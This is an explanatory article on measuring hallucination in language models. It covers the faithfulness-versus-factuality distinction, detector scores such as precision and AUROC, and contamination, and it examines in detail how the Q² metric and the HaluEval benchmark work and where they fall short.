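# Measuring hallucination in language models with Q², HaluEval and ANAH, and the limits of fixed tests

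## What hallucination benchmarks measure and how to choose one

A hallucination is content in a language model's output that contradicts its source or the facts, or that neither supports. Language models write by predicting which words are likely to come next, and they can state an invented date as fluently as a correct one. Hallucination benchmarks are standard tests that measure this problem. Some estimate how often a model hallucinates, and others estimate how well a checking tool detects hallucinations in existing text.

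The meaning of "hallucination" has widened over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations that had little to do with the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if that part was true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the term came to cover factual errors too.

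### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is how well an output agrees with the document the model received. Factuality is how well it agrees with the world, whether or not there was a document. The reference document is the text someone checks an output against.

Suppose a model receives a one-line document that says "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" and a request to describe the tower. It answers, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. Gustave Eiffel's company built it." The first sentence is faithful to the document but false, because the document misprints 1889 as 1899. The second is true but unfaithful, because nothing in the document supports it. A human annotator would flag only the second sentence when checking against the document alone, and only the first when checking against an encyclopedia. Both checks would count half the sentences as hallucinated, but they would flag different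 sentences.

*A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the distinction between faithfulness and factuality with a source that misprints the album title "1989" as "1988". A summary that repeats the misprint is faithful but not factual. Many readers would prefer a factual summary that corrects the title, but a strict faithfulness test penalises the correction.

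Two surveys, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), count both kinds of failure as hallucination. *HalluScan* (2026) adds a third, in which the model ignores an explicit constraint in the user's request.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, instead call an output hallucinated only if it is inconsistent with the model's input ("intrinsic" hallucination) or its training data ("extrinsic"). A model whose training data ended in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By 2025 that was wrong, but it matched what the model had learned, so they class it as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. They separate the two partly on practical grounds, because a model can avoid inventing things by declining to answer, but declining doesn't add to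 its knowledge.

This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about species and shops that do not exist. They also use "extrinsic" differently from an older, still common definition, in which an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source document neither supports nor contradicts.

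Liu and colleagues argue that any claim of hallucination depends on three choices that benchmark makers often leave unstated: what counts as the true state of the world, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the passage takes precedence, but correct if the real world does.

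In their formal version, a checker splits the output into separate claims and marks each one true, false or unknown under those choices. The output counts as hallucinated if at least one claim is false. Many benchmarks also count unknown claims, which can change the result a lot. In *ANAH*, Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024) labelled English answers that a small model had written without a reference document, and found that 24.07% of the sentences contradicted the reference and another 32.94% had no support in it. The hallucination rate is therefore 24% of sentences, or 57% if unsupported sentences count.

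### What is under test

A benchmark may test the model that writes a text, the detector that checks it, or the metric that scores it. A detector can be anything from a simple rule to a large model. An LLM judge is a detector made by prompting a general language model to grade another model's output. Anyone can also turn a metric into a detector by flagging every text that scores below some cut-off. Evaluators test a writing model by collecting its output and labeling it, but to test a detector or a metric they need text that already has trustworthy labels.

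Q² (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) is a metric for chatbots that base their replies on a passage of text. It scores how well a reply agrees with the passage, from 0 to 1, and needs no ideal reply for comparison. To test whether the scores were meaningful, the researchers also labelled 1,088 replies from two dialogue systems by hand. Qi and colleagues therefore list Q² in their survey as both a dataset and a metric.

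HaluEval mainly tests whether a model can tell if a text contains a hallucination. To build it, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 30,000 plausible but wrong answers, dialogue replies and summaries, and had human annotators label another 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies. For each generated item, the model being tested receives either the correct version or the hallucinated one at random, so guessing scores about 50%. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 62.59% on the question-answering part, although ChatGPT had written the errors in it.

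A high HaluEval score therefore shows that a model spots planted errors, but the same model could still make many of its own, such as inventing a citation when a user asks for one. HaluEval also includes 5,000 replies that ChatGPT wrote to user requests, and annotators found hallucinations in 977 of them, or 19.5%. Li and colleagues kept only the requests for which three ChatGPT replies differed most, because they expected hallucinations there, so the figure probably overstates how often ChatGPT hallucinated in ordinary use in 2023. It also doesn't describe current models.

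ANAH is a dataset of about 12,000 sentences from some 4,300 answers in English and Chinese, labelled for hallucination. It comes with annotator models trained to produce such labels. Researchers can use the dataset to test a hallucination detector, or run an annotator model on new answers to estimate how often another model hallucinates.

That second use shows how the roles overlap in practice. Bang and colleagues call detection "a distinct task from hallucination evaluation", but their own evaluation relies on detectors, including the annotator from ANAH-v2, ANAH's successor. The software company Vectara has ranked writing models since 2023 with a trained detector called HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from Vectara, introduces an LLM judge called FaithJudge for a newer ranking, because its developers had seen limitations in existing detection methods.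 (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model answers using documents found by a search.) The detector's missed hallucinations and false flags affect the rate reported for the writing model, so the detector needs to be tested first.

Hallucination benchmarks differ enough that the same model can do very well on one and poorly on another. Bang and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o on Vectara's summarization test in December 2024. On their own short questions, which GPT-4o had to answer without a source document, it was wrong in 45.15% of the answers it attempted. *HalluHard* (2026) uses 950 multi-turn conversations on legal, medical, research and coding topics. On this benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it.

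A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals, rather than among all questions. In November 2026, a version of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%, but a different model, Claude Fable 5.1, had the highest accuracy, 68%.

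### The terms in which results appear

Many detectors use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" entails that the tower opened in the nineteenth century, contradicts an opening in 1889, and is neutral on who built it. *HalluScan* describes NLI as particularly effective for checking text against a source. However, NLI also carries over any error in that source, so a detector using the example sentence as its source would reject 1889, the correct year.

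A test of Q² by Honovich and colleagues illustrates the usual scores for a detector. They ran Q² on equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent replies and flagged every reply that scored 0.5 or below. This caught about 87 of every 100 inconsistent replies and wrongly flagged about 32 of every 100 consistent ones.

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of hallucinations that a detector flags, here 87%. Specificity is the share of sound content that it does not flag, here 68%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated, here 87 out of 119, or 73%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which comes to 0.79 and falls sharply if either is low. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here about 77%.

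Some of these figures depend heavily on prevalence, the true share of hallucinated items in the set. Half the replies in this trial were inconsistent. If only 100 in 1,000 were, and Q² kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would catch 87 of them and raise 289 false alarms, so precision would drop from 73% to 23%. Accuracy would be about 70%, while a detector that flagged nothing would score 90%. This calculation is only illustrative, because Honovich and colleagues chose the cut-off arbitrarily and picked inconsistent replies that were hard to spot. But many test sets are balanced by design, including HaluEval's generated part, and precision on a balanced set is a poor guide to false alarms where hallucinations are rare.

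AUROC doesn't require a cut-off. It is the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucination above a random answer without one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are, which helps in comparing detectors across datasets but also means that a detector with a good AUROC can raise many false alarms. All of these scores depend on the human labels being correct. Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

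### Static and dynamic benchmarks

A static benchmark keeps the same items and labels after publication, whereas the makers of a dynamic benchmark generate or replace items for each round of evaluation. The main reason for this extra work is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. In *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that developers gather training text from the same internet where researchers publish their tests. Chen and colleagues also count reworded copies of an item as contamination, but note that other researchers dispute this.

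A model's behaviour can reveal contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The experimenters removed an answer option from each question, and GPT-4 supplied the exact missing words 57% of the time.

HaluEval and ANAH are static. Ji and colleagues wrote new questions for ANAH so that models would not have met them before, but this advantage began to fade once the dataset was public. Q² can be run on any new reply, though the labelled replies that support it date from 2021. HalluLens is partly dynamic because a language model writes 5,000 new short questions from Wikipedia for each evaluation. Changing the questions could make scores hard to compare, but the standard deviation over three runs was less than 1.01% on average. However, *Uncheatable Eval* (2026),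 which scores models on newly published text, warns that a recent date alone does not show that a test set is free of text that models have already seen.

### Choosing an instrument

The choice of benchmark depends first on whether the aim is to test a model's own writing or its ability to check someone else's. After that, it depends mainly on whether a reference document exists, because Q² cannot run without one and ANAH's labels all depend on one.

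The unit of measurement also matters because it can reverse a ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models recommend software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five when counted per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest when counted per response (2.15%). Its per-response rate was low mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests, and a refusal contains no invented package. Someone who wants to correct an answer needs labels on sentences or on answer spans, the short phrases that answer a particular question. One label per response may be enough to decide whether to show an answer at all.

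The first three rows of the table cover Q², HaluEval and ANAH. The last two are for measuring how often a model hallucinates when it writes, which none of those three measures directly for current models.

| Question | Reference document | Unit labelled | Who or what labels | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this reply agree with the text behind it? | Required | Answer span, averaged over the response | Automatic question-answering and NLI models | Q², by Honovich and colleagues |
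| Can this model or detector recognise an invented error? | Behind the 30,000 generated items; none for the 5,000 chat replies | Response | ChatGPT, by writing the errors; human annotators for the chat replies | HaluEval, by Li and colleagues |
| Which sentences of this answer are wrong, and in what way? | Required | Sentence | GPT-4, then human annotators; an annotator model for new answers | ANAH, by Ji and colleagues |
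| How often does a model stray from a document it summarises? | Required | Response | A trained detector or an LLM judge | Vectara's rankings |
| How often does a model answer wrongly from memory? | A Wikipedia passage that the model does not see | Attempted answer | An LLM judge | The short questions in HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues |

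## How Q² scores an answer by asking questions about it

If a chatbot's reply agrees with the passage it is based on, a question about the reply should have the same answer in both texts. Q² scores a reply by testing whether this holds. Two earlier metrics, FEQA and QAGS, used the same test in 2020 to check summaries against their source articles. Honovich and colleagues adapted it to chatbots, whose replies mix facts with opinions and small talk.

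Q² also compares answers differently from the earlier metrics FEQA and QAGS. Those metrics count shared words, so they treat "US" and "United States" as different answers, whereas Q² uses natural language inference. Qi and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, listing FEQA and QAGS among metrics that compare wording and Q² among those that compare meaning.

### From a reply to a score

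Q² takes a reply and a reference document, which in the main test was a short text from Wikipedia. A standard text-processing tool first marks the named entities and noun phrases in the reply. A question-generating model then writes five candidate questions that each marked phrase is meant to answer. In "coffee is very acidic", for example, the tool marks "coffee" and the model writes "What is very acidic?"

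Some of these questions are faulty, so a second, question-answering model tries to answer each one from the reply. Q² discards any question whose answer is not identical to the marked phrase, and keeps the highest-ranked question that passes. It also discards questions that have "I" or "you" as their subject or contain "my" or "your", because a statement like "I love cats" needs no support from a document.

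The question-answering model then answers the remaining questions from the reference document. It returns either a phrase from the document or no answer at all. Each question receives a score that depends on how the two answers compare:

| Comparison of the two answers | Score |
|---|---|
| They use the same words | 1 |
| The document's answer entails the reply's answer | 1 |
| The two answers contradict each other | 0 |
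| The document contains no answer | 0 |
| The NLI model finds them neutral | Word overlap (F1), from 0 to 1 |

Q² puts the question in front of both answers to give the NLI model context. For example, if the question is "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed?" and the answer is "LA" in the reply and "Los Angeles" in the document, the premise is the question followed by "Los Angeles" and the hypothesis is the question followed by "LA". A reply's score is the average over its questions, and a chatbot's score is the average over its replies. A contradiction and a missing answer both count as 0, so the score alone doesn't show whether a reply contradicted its source or added information the source doesn't contain.

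Sometimes Q² has no usable question about a reply, for example because the reply is small talk or contains a pronoun that makes sense only from earlier in the conversation, as in "he won an album of his own in 2015". Q² then runs the NLI model once on the whole reply and the whole document, and scores the reply 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. This happened for about 6–8% of the replies that Honovich and colleagues had selected for their test, but for around 20% of randomly sampled replies, so perhaps one score in five would involve no questions in ordinary use.

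Honovich and colleagues describe this fallback in two incompatible ways. In the method section, the reply is the premise and the document is the hypothesis. In the results section, they reverse the order and note that the fallback uses exactly the same settings. The order can change the verdict. A document that reads "The tower opened in 1889 and is made of iron" entails the reply "The tower opened in 1889", but the reply doesn't entail the document. This faithful reply should score 1 if the document is the premise and 0.5 if the reply is. At the cut-off they used, 0.5 counts as inconsistent. A reimplementation of Q² should use the document as the premise, since the aim is to check whether the document supports the reply.

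### Two worked examples

A chatbot discussing giant pandas was given a document containing the sentence "The giant panda is a conservation reliant vulnerable species". It replied that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species". Q² marked "vulnerable species" in the reply and generated the question "What are they reliant on?" The answer in the document was "conservation", so the question scored 0. Nearly every word of the claim appears in the document, so a metric that only counted shared words could easily have missed the error.

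In the second example, Q² found a mismatch in a faithful reply. The document read "Purple is a color intermediate between blue and red", and the chatbot replied, "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." One of the two valid questions generated from the reply was "What is purple?" The answer in the reply is "my favorite color", which differs from the answer in the document. The filter for personal statements didn't catch this question because "my" is in the answer, not in the question.

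If that question scores 0 and the other scores 1, the average is 0.5 and Q² classes a faithful reply as inconsistent. If the NLI model had labeled the two answers neutral rather than contradictory, the question would have scored about 0.2 for the shared word "color". The average would then have been about 0.6, and Q² would have classed the reply as consistent.

### The evidence from 2021

The 1,088 labelled replies came from two chatbots, MemNet and dodecaDialogue, in conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which each reply should draw on a sentence from Wikipedia. Three of the researchers read replies until they had 150 consistent and 150 inconsistent ones from each chatbot, then labelled the other chatbot's replies in the same conversations. The three agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.853 on a sample of 100.

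On the 600 selected replies, Q² had an accuracy of 77.3%. A version that compared answers by word overlap reached 73.1%, and the NLI model alone, applied to the whole reply, reached 65.3%. Most of the gain over plain NLI therefore came from breaking the reply into questions, and about four points came from the better comparison of answers.

Q² also gave consistent replies higher average scores than inconsistent ones. For dodecaDialogue, the averages were 0.70 for consistent replies, 0.50 for a random sample and 0.24 for inconsistent replies. Unanswerable questions explain much of the gap. The document had no answer for 55% of the questions about inconsistent replies, compared with 15% for consistent ones. As a check, the researchers paired replies with documents from unrelated conversations. The average score fell to 0, and 99.6% of the questions were unanswerable.

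Results on two other datasets were more modest. Topical-Chat contains conversations based on Wikipedia, newspaper articles and Reddit posts. Human annotators had rated how well 260 of the replies used that material, and the rank correlation between Q² and their ratings was 0.46, barely above the 0.45 of USR, an existing dialogue metric. A reply can use the material without being faithful to it, so this is only indirect evidence. Dialogue NLI pairs a speaker's statements with that speaker's earlier remarks or a short description of them. Q² classified 74.5% of these pairs correctly, compared with 67.4% for NLI alone. For this test the researchers turned off the filter for personal statements and tuned the cut-off to 0.1, compared with 0.5 for Wizard of Wikipedia.

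The Q² paper also reports tests that replaced the question-generating model and the question-answering model, one at a time, with smaller versions. The ranking of systems hardly changed, but the scores did. With the smaller question generator, the average for consistent dodecaDialogue replies dropped from 0.70 to 0.60. With the smaller question-answering model, scores rose for both consistent and inconsistent replies. Q² scores from different implementations are therefore not directly comparable, and a cut-off chosen for one may not suit another.

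### Why it can rank systems well and still misjudge a reply

The most impressive figure in the 2021 paper is a correlation of 0.98 between Q² and human judgements of whole systems. To simulate these systems, Honovich and colleagues took 244 conversations for which they had both a consistent and an inconsistent reply, and repeatedly drew samples of 350 replies in which 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% were inconsistent. They compared the ranking by Q² with the true ranking and averaged the result over 1,000 repetitions.

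A high correlation is easier to reach when there are only five systems to rank. A perfect ranking gives 1, and swapping two neighbouring systems gives 0.9. In the same test, simple word overlap averaged 0.88 and NLI alone averaged 0.92, although NLI had classified barely 65% of single replies correctly.

A metric can misjudge many single replies and still rank chatbots correctly, because many of its errors cancel out in an average. Suppose a share *p* of a chatbot's replies are inconsistent, and Q² has the sensitivity (86.7%) and specificity (67.9%) measured on the selected replies. It would then flag 0.867*p* + 0.321(1 − *p*) of all replies, or 0.321 + 0.546*p*. This share rises steadily with *p*, so Q² would rank chatbots correctly given enough replies. It would flag about 35% of replies from a chatbot with 5% inconsistent replies, and about 46% from one with 25%. Most flags on either chatbot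 would still be false alarms, because inconsistent replies are the minority.

The calculation assumes that Q² makes errors at the same rate on every chatbot, which may not be true. A chatbot that talks a lot about its favourite colours would lose points on questions like "What is purple?" and could rank below one that hallucinates more. The simulation couldn't reveal this problem because all five systems drew on the same pool of replies.

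### How it compares with NLI and QuestEval

In *TRUE* (2022), Honovich and colleagues argued that correlations for whole systems don't show how well a metric judges individual texts. They converted 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking claims to a common format, with each text labeled consistent or inconsistent, and measured the AUROC of 12 metrics.

The team rebuilt Q² with a much larger language model, T5-11B, for all three of its components. They relaxed the filter to allow questions whose answers in the reply roughly matched the marked phrase. For comparison, they trained another T5-11B model to do NLI on the whole text. They also tried averaging the scores of Q², this NLI model and SummaC, which runs NLI on pairs of sentences.

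| Texts | Q² | NLI | Q², NLI and SummaC averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia replies labelled for Q² | 0.809 | 0.727 | 0.828 |
| Dialogue claims (DialFact) | 0.861 | 0.777 | 0.904 |
| Dialogue replies (BEGIN) | 0.797 | 0.826 | 0.862 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 0.897 | 0.864 | 0.912 |
| One-sentence news summaries (QAGS-XSum) | 0.709 | 0.838 | 0.848 |
| One-sentence news summaries (MNBM) | 0.687 | 0.779 | 0.766 |
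| Average over nine datasets | 0.807 | 0.815 | 0.860 |

On average, Q² and NLI were almost level. Q² did better on two of the three dialogue datasets, including its own, and NLI did much better on one-sentence summaries of news articles. Q²'s large lead over NLI in 2021 doesn't extend to other kinds of text, and it may have come partly from the small size of the NLI model in that test. In *TRUE*, replacing the T5-11B NLI model with a smaller one lowered average AUROC by 4.7 points. The combined score was the best on most datasets, which suggests that the methods make different mistakes. Anyone with the resources to run several detectors therefore has good reason to include a question-based one.

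QuestEval, a question-based metric for summaries from 2021, averaged only 0.714. Like Q², it generates questions from the summary and looks for answers in the source, but it also generates questions from the source and looks for answers in the summary. The second set of questions can reveal important content that the summary left out, but it also makes the score a mix of faithfulness and completeness, which is a disadvantage in a test of faithfulness alone. The team used the public version of QuestEval, which runs on smaller models than their rebuilt Q², so the nine-point gap doesn't show that QuestEval's design is worse.

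The team also examined 180 texts that at least one of the three best metrics had misjudged. In 21 of them, the error was subtle. For example, one source reported that the French politician François Fillon and his wife had answered police questions over claims that she "was paid for fake work", and the summary changed this to claims that she "worked illegally". Most of the questions Q² generated had the same answer in both texts, so the average score stayed high. Using the lowest question score instead of the average would catch more of these errors, but one bad question would then be enough to give an accurate text a low score.

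Some of the metrics' apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. Of 80 texts that all three metrics appeared to misjudge, 35 had the wrong label, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100.

### How it compares with LLM judges

By 2025 the main alternative to Q² was to ask a general language model to judge the reply against the document. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Q² with GPT-4o-mini, which the paper labels GPT-4 although it is a smaller model. The test data were three sets of dialogue replies from BEGIN and the dialogue and question-answering parts of HaluEval. Across these five sets, GPT-4o-mini had an average F1 of 0.74 and Q² had 0.57. These F1 scores average the results for hallucinated and sound replies, weighted by how common each is. GPT-4o-mini scored higher on all four dialogue sets, but on HaluEval's question-answering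 part Q² scored 0.87 and GPT-4o-mini 0.66.

These figures may understate Q². On one BEGIN set it scored 0.40, while two other metrics that flagged nearly every reply as hallucinated scored 0.75. Q² could have matched them with a cut-off high enough to flag everything, so the cut-off behind the 0.40 was not the best available. Kulkarni and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all cut-offs. Q² averaged 0.68 on this measure, beating most of the other metrics that produce a continuous score. That number isn't comparable with the judge's F1, so the size of the judge's lead remains uncertain.

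*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that studies comparing several metrics often found LLM judges the most reliable. But it cites evidence that these judges tend to overestimate faithfulness and do worse on longer answers.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added increasing numbers of factual errors to answers. LLM judges' scores generally tracked the number of errors less closely than scores from methods that split an answer into statements and checked each one. One of the judges had only 4 billion parameters, making it far smaller than the models most people would choose. The result suggests that breaking a text into parts, as Q² does, can still help, though the methods that did better used statements rather than questions.

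Language models can also carry out the steps of a question-based metric. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write the questions, including "how" and "why" questions, and answer them from the source. They compared the metric's scores with human ratings of summaries using Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the metric agreed with the ratings better than three older question-based metrics did on five of seven datasets. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, its correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.57 for QuestEval. With an 8-billion-parameter model it was 0.48, so the choice of model mattered more than the change of method.

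Long documents remained difficult. On government reports of around 27,000 words, the 32-billion-parameter version's correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 depending on how it compared answers, and none of those figures was statistically significant. QuestEval's correlation on the same reports was negative.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't include a direct LLM judge in their comparison, and *Can We Trust the Judges?* doesn't cover question-based metrics. None of these studies ran both approaches on the same current model, which would be the most useful experiment. An LLM judge is the easier starting point for a new project in 2026, but there is little evidence that it beats a modernised Q².

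### Finding the error within a reply

Honovich and colleagues say a major advantage of Q² is that a reader can see where a reply went wrong by looking at each question and its two answers. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, tested this claim on QuestEval and a newer metric of the same type, QAFactEval. They used news summaries in which human annotators had marked which words were wrong. Both metrics were worse at locating errors than a trivial method that flagged words missing from the article.

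The main cause was that the questions repeated errors from the summary. One summary correctly mentioned a collection of matchbox labels but invented that it went back 15 years. The question about the correct phrase, "matchbox labels", was "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article didn't mention 15 years, so a good question-answering model should find no answer, and the metric then flags the correct phrase. In one set of faulty summaries, 93% of QAFactEval's questions and 45% of QuestEval's contained invented material.

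Kamoi and colleagues found that the metric located errors no better when people wrote the questions. They had people write 2,186 questions for 150 summaries, some as short as possible and some as detailed as possible. Short questions repeated fewer of the summaries' errors but were often ambiguous. For example, one summary's only answer to "Where was there heavy rain?" was Cambridgeshire, but the article also mentioned rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire.

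These mistakes do less harm to the verdict on a whole text, because a question can only repeat an error if the text contains one, but they can still distort the score. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) applied Q² to a summary that said a man "died of measles", when the article said that doctors had not established the cause of death. Four of the five questions failed, mostly because they assumed that he had died of measles. They then split the summary into 12 much simpler questions, each covering a single relation, such as "Who died?" and "How did someone die?" The article supported seven of the 12 answers, which raised the summary's score from 20% to 58%.

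The researchers compared both methods with human judgment by asking people which summary was more faithful in each of 37 pairs of news summaries. The correlation with people's preferences was 0.2 for the older question-based method and 0.73 for the researchers' own. Human annotators checked each answer to produce the 0.73, and the correlation fell to 0.54 when GPT-4o checked the answers instead. On 16 pairs of short biographies, the older method scored higher, 0.81 against 0.71, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be due to chance.

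### What Q² cannot detect

Because Q² measures only faithfulness, it doesn't detect errors in the document itself. Using it on a chatbot that answers from memory would first require finding a trustworthy reference document for every answer.

Q² also can't detect omissions, because all of its questions come from the reply. If a leaflet reads "The drug is safe for adults but dangerous for children" and a chatbot replies that the drug is safe for adults, every question about the reply will have a matching answer, even though the reply could badly mislead a parent. QuestEval's second set of questions is one remedy. Nguyen and colleagues similarly give a summary a separate score for the share of key questions about the document that it answers.

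The hardest errors for Q² to detect are those outside the phrases it marks. In the summaries that Kamoi and colleagues studied, about 26% of the wrong words were not part of any name or noun phrase. A typical case is a wrong verb, as when a document reads "The company sold the factory" and the reply is "The company bought the factory". Q² would mark "the company" and "the factory", and might generate the question "What did the company buy?" An accurate question-answering model would find no answer in the document, but a less accurate one would return "the factory". That answer would match the marked phrase, and the reply would receive a perfect score.

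## How HaluEval builds a test from invented errors

To test Q², Honovich and colleagues had to read chatbot replies until they had found enough bad ones. HaluEval avoided most of this work by having ChatGPT produce the errors. The researchers started with questions, conversations and news articles that already came with a correct text, and ChatGPT wrote a false version of each text. These items needed no separate labelling, because the researchers already knew which text was false.

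### How ChatGPT wrote the errors

The 30,000 generated items come in equal numbers from three older datasets. HotpotQA contains questions about facts in Wikipedia, OpenDialKG contains conversations based on a store of linked facts, and CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles with summaries written by people.

For each question, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a background text, the right answer, and instructions to write a plausible but false answer. The instructions listed several ways to go wrong, with examples. In one example, the question is which highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as the Midland Trail. The right answer, supported by the background text, is "U.S. Highway 60", and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70". Li and colleagues also told ChatGPT to make false answers and summaries no more than about five words longer than the correct ones.

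Each task had its own list of error patterns:

| Task | What ChatGPT had to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Misunderstand the question | 2,280 |
| Question answering | Contradict the background text | 1,378 |
| Question answering | Answer too generally or too specifically | 5,102 |
| Question answering | Draw a conclusion the background text doesn't support | 1,240 |
| Dialogue | Replace a name or thing with a very similar one | 8,330 |
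| Dialogue | Replace it with a dissimilar one | 1,196 |
| Dialogue | Replace it with one of a different type | 474 |
| Summaries | Add something true that the article doesn't support | 2,614 |
| Summaries | Invent information | 3,562 |
| Summaries | Contradict the article | 3,824 |

The first two counts may be swapped, because Li and colleagues' prompt lists those patterns in the opposite order from their paper.

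Some of these patterns stretch the meaning of hallucination. Just over half the question-answering items use the pattern in which the answer is too general or too specific. For example, "a highway in Kentucky" would be a useless answer to the question about Zilpo Road, but not a false one.

The pattern of adding something true to a summary can also be hard to apply. In the example given to ChatGPT, the article is about a neglected chameleon found at Marl Park, and the false summary places the animal in "a Cardiff park". The article never mentions Cardiff, but the supposedly correct summary also says the chameleon was found in Cardiff Bay.

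ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each item, one after receiving all the instructions at once and the other after receiving them piece by piece in a conversation. Li and colleagues expected the two methods to produce different kinds of errors.

ChatGPT then chose which version to keep. The prompt was to pick the "best and correct answer", and it included an example in which one answer was right. In the actual task, both answers were meant to be false, so ChatGPT would tend to pick the one closest to the truth, which should also be the hardest to recognise as false.

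If ChatGPT had accidentally written a correct answer, it would probably have chosen that answer in this selection step, and the benchmark would have labelled it a hallucination. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the items depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions, and that the items still need quality control.

### The replies that people labelled

The other 5,000 items come from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 requests used to train models to follow instructions. Li and colleagues used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to pick the requests on which ChatGPT's three answers differed most.

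Three human annotators checked the reply to each of these requests, using a search engine where necessary. They marked any words that were unverifiable, non-factual or irrelevant. A majority vote decided each label, and agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.811. When asked for the oldest photo of a cat, for example, ChatGPT named "Cat with Blue Ribbon", supposedly taken by Antoine Claudet in 1840. The annotators marked the title, the photographer and the date as hallucinated.

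The 19.5% rate comes from replies to fewer than a tenth of Alpaca's requests. If ChatGPT had hallucinated in none of its replies to the other 47,000, its rate on the whole dataset would have been 1.9%. If the selection worked as intended, the true rate was therefore between 1.9% and 19.5%. But the selection may not have worked as intended, because three answers to a creative request can differ widely without any of them being false, and stories were among the most common topics in the selected set.

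### What models scored in 2023

Models answered the recognition test with "Yes" or "No". For summaries, the prompt included the article. For questions and dialogue, it left out the background text, so the model had to rely on its own knowledge. HaluEval therefore tests faithfulness on summaries but factuality on questions and dialogue.

The table shows some of the accuracies Li and colleagues reported, in percent. The last two rows give the scores a model would get by always giving the same answer.

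| Model | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | Chat replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 | 79.44 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 60.05 | 60.81 | 47.77 | 80.42 |
| Claude 2 | 69.78 | 64.73 | 57.75 | 75.00 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 49.60 | 43.99 | 49.55 | 20.46 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 6.68 | 17.55 | 20.63 | 9.54 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 60.34 | 46.35 | 45.62 | 19.48 |
| Always "No" | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 80.46 |
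| Always "Yes" | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 19.54 |

The scores on chat replies are almost no evidence that the models can recognize hallucinations. InstructGPT had the highest score, but a model that always answered "No" would have done just as well. Llama 2 and Vicuna scored about the same as one that always answered "Yes".

On the generated items, ChatGPT made different kinds of mistakes in different tasks, which its accuracy doesn't show. It missed 3,109 planted errors in answers, 891 in dialogue and 3,868 in summaries. If half of the 10,000 items in each task contained an error, it missed about 62% of the false answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the right ones. In summaries it missed about 77% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 6% of the correct items, while in dialogue it missed only about 18% but wrongly flagged about 37%. These estimates also assume that the counts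 and the accuracies come from the same run.

Just over half of the false answers that ChatGPT missed, 1,559 of 3,109, followed a pattern that Li and colleagues identify as misunderstanding the question. Only 23% of the items followed this pattern, so it seems to have been unusually hard for ChatGPT to detect. Li and colleagues make a similar point about dialogue, where 52% of the misses involved replacing something with a very similar thing. However, 83% of the dialogue items were of this kind, so ChatGPT missed them less often than the others.

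At least one of the published counts for summaries must be wrong, because they include 3,106 misses for a pattern with only 2,614 items. Anyone who wants to use the breakdown by pattern should recalculate it from the data.

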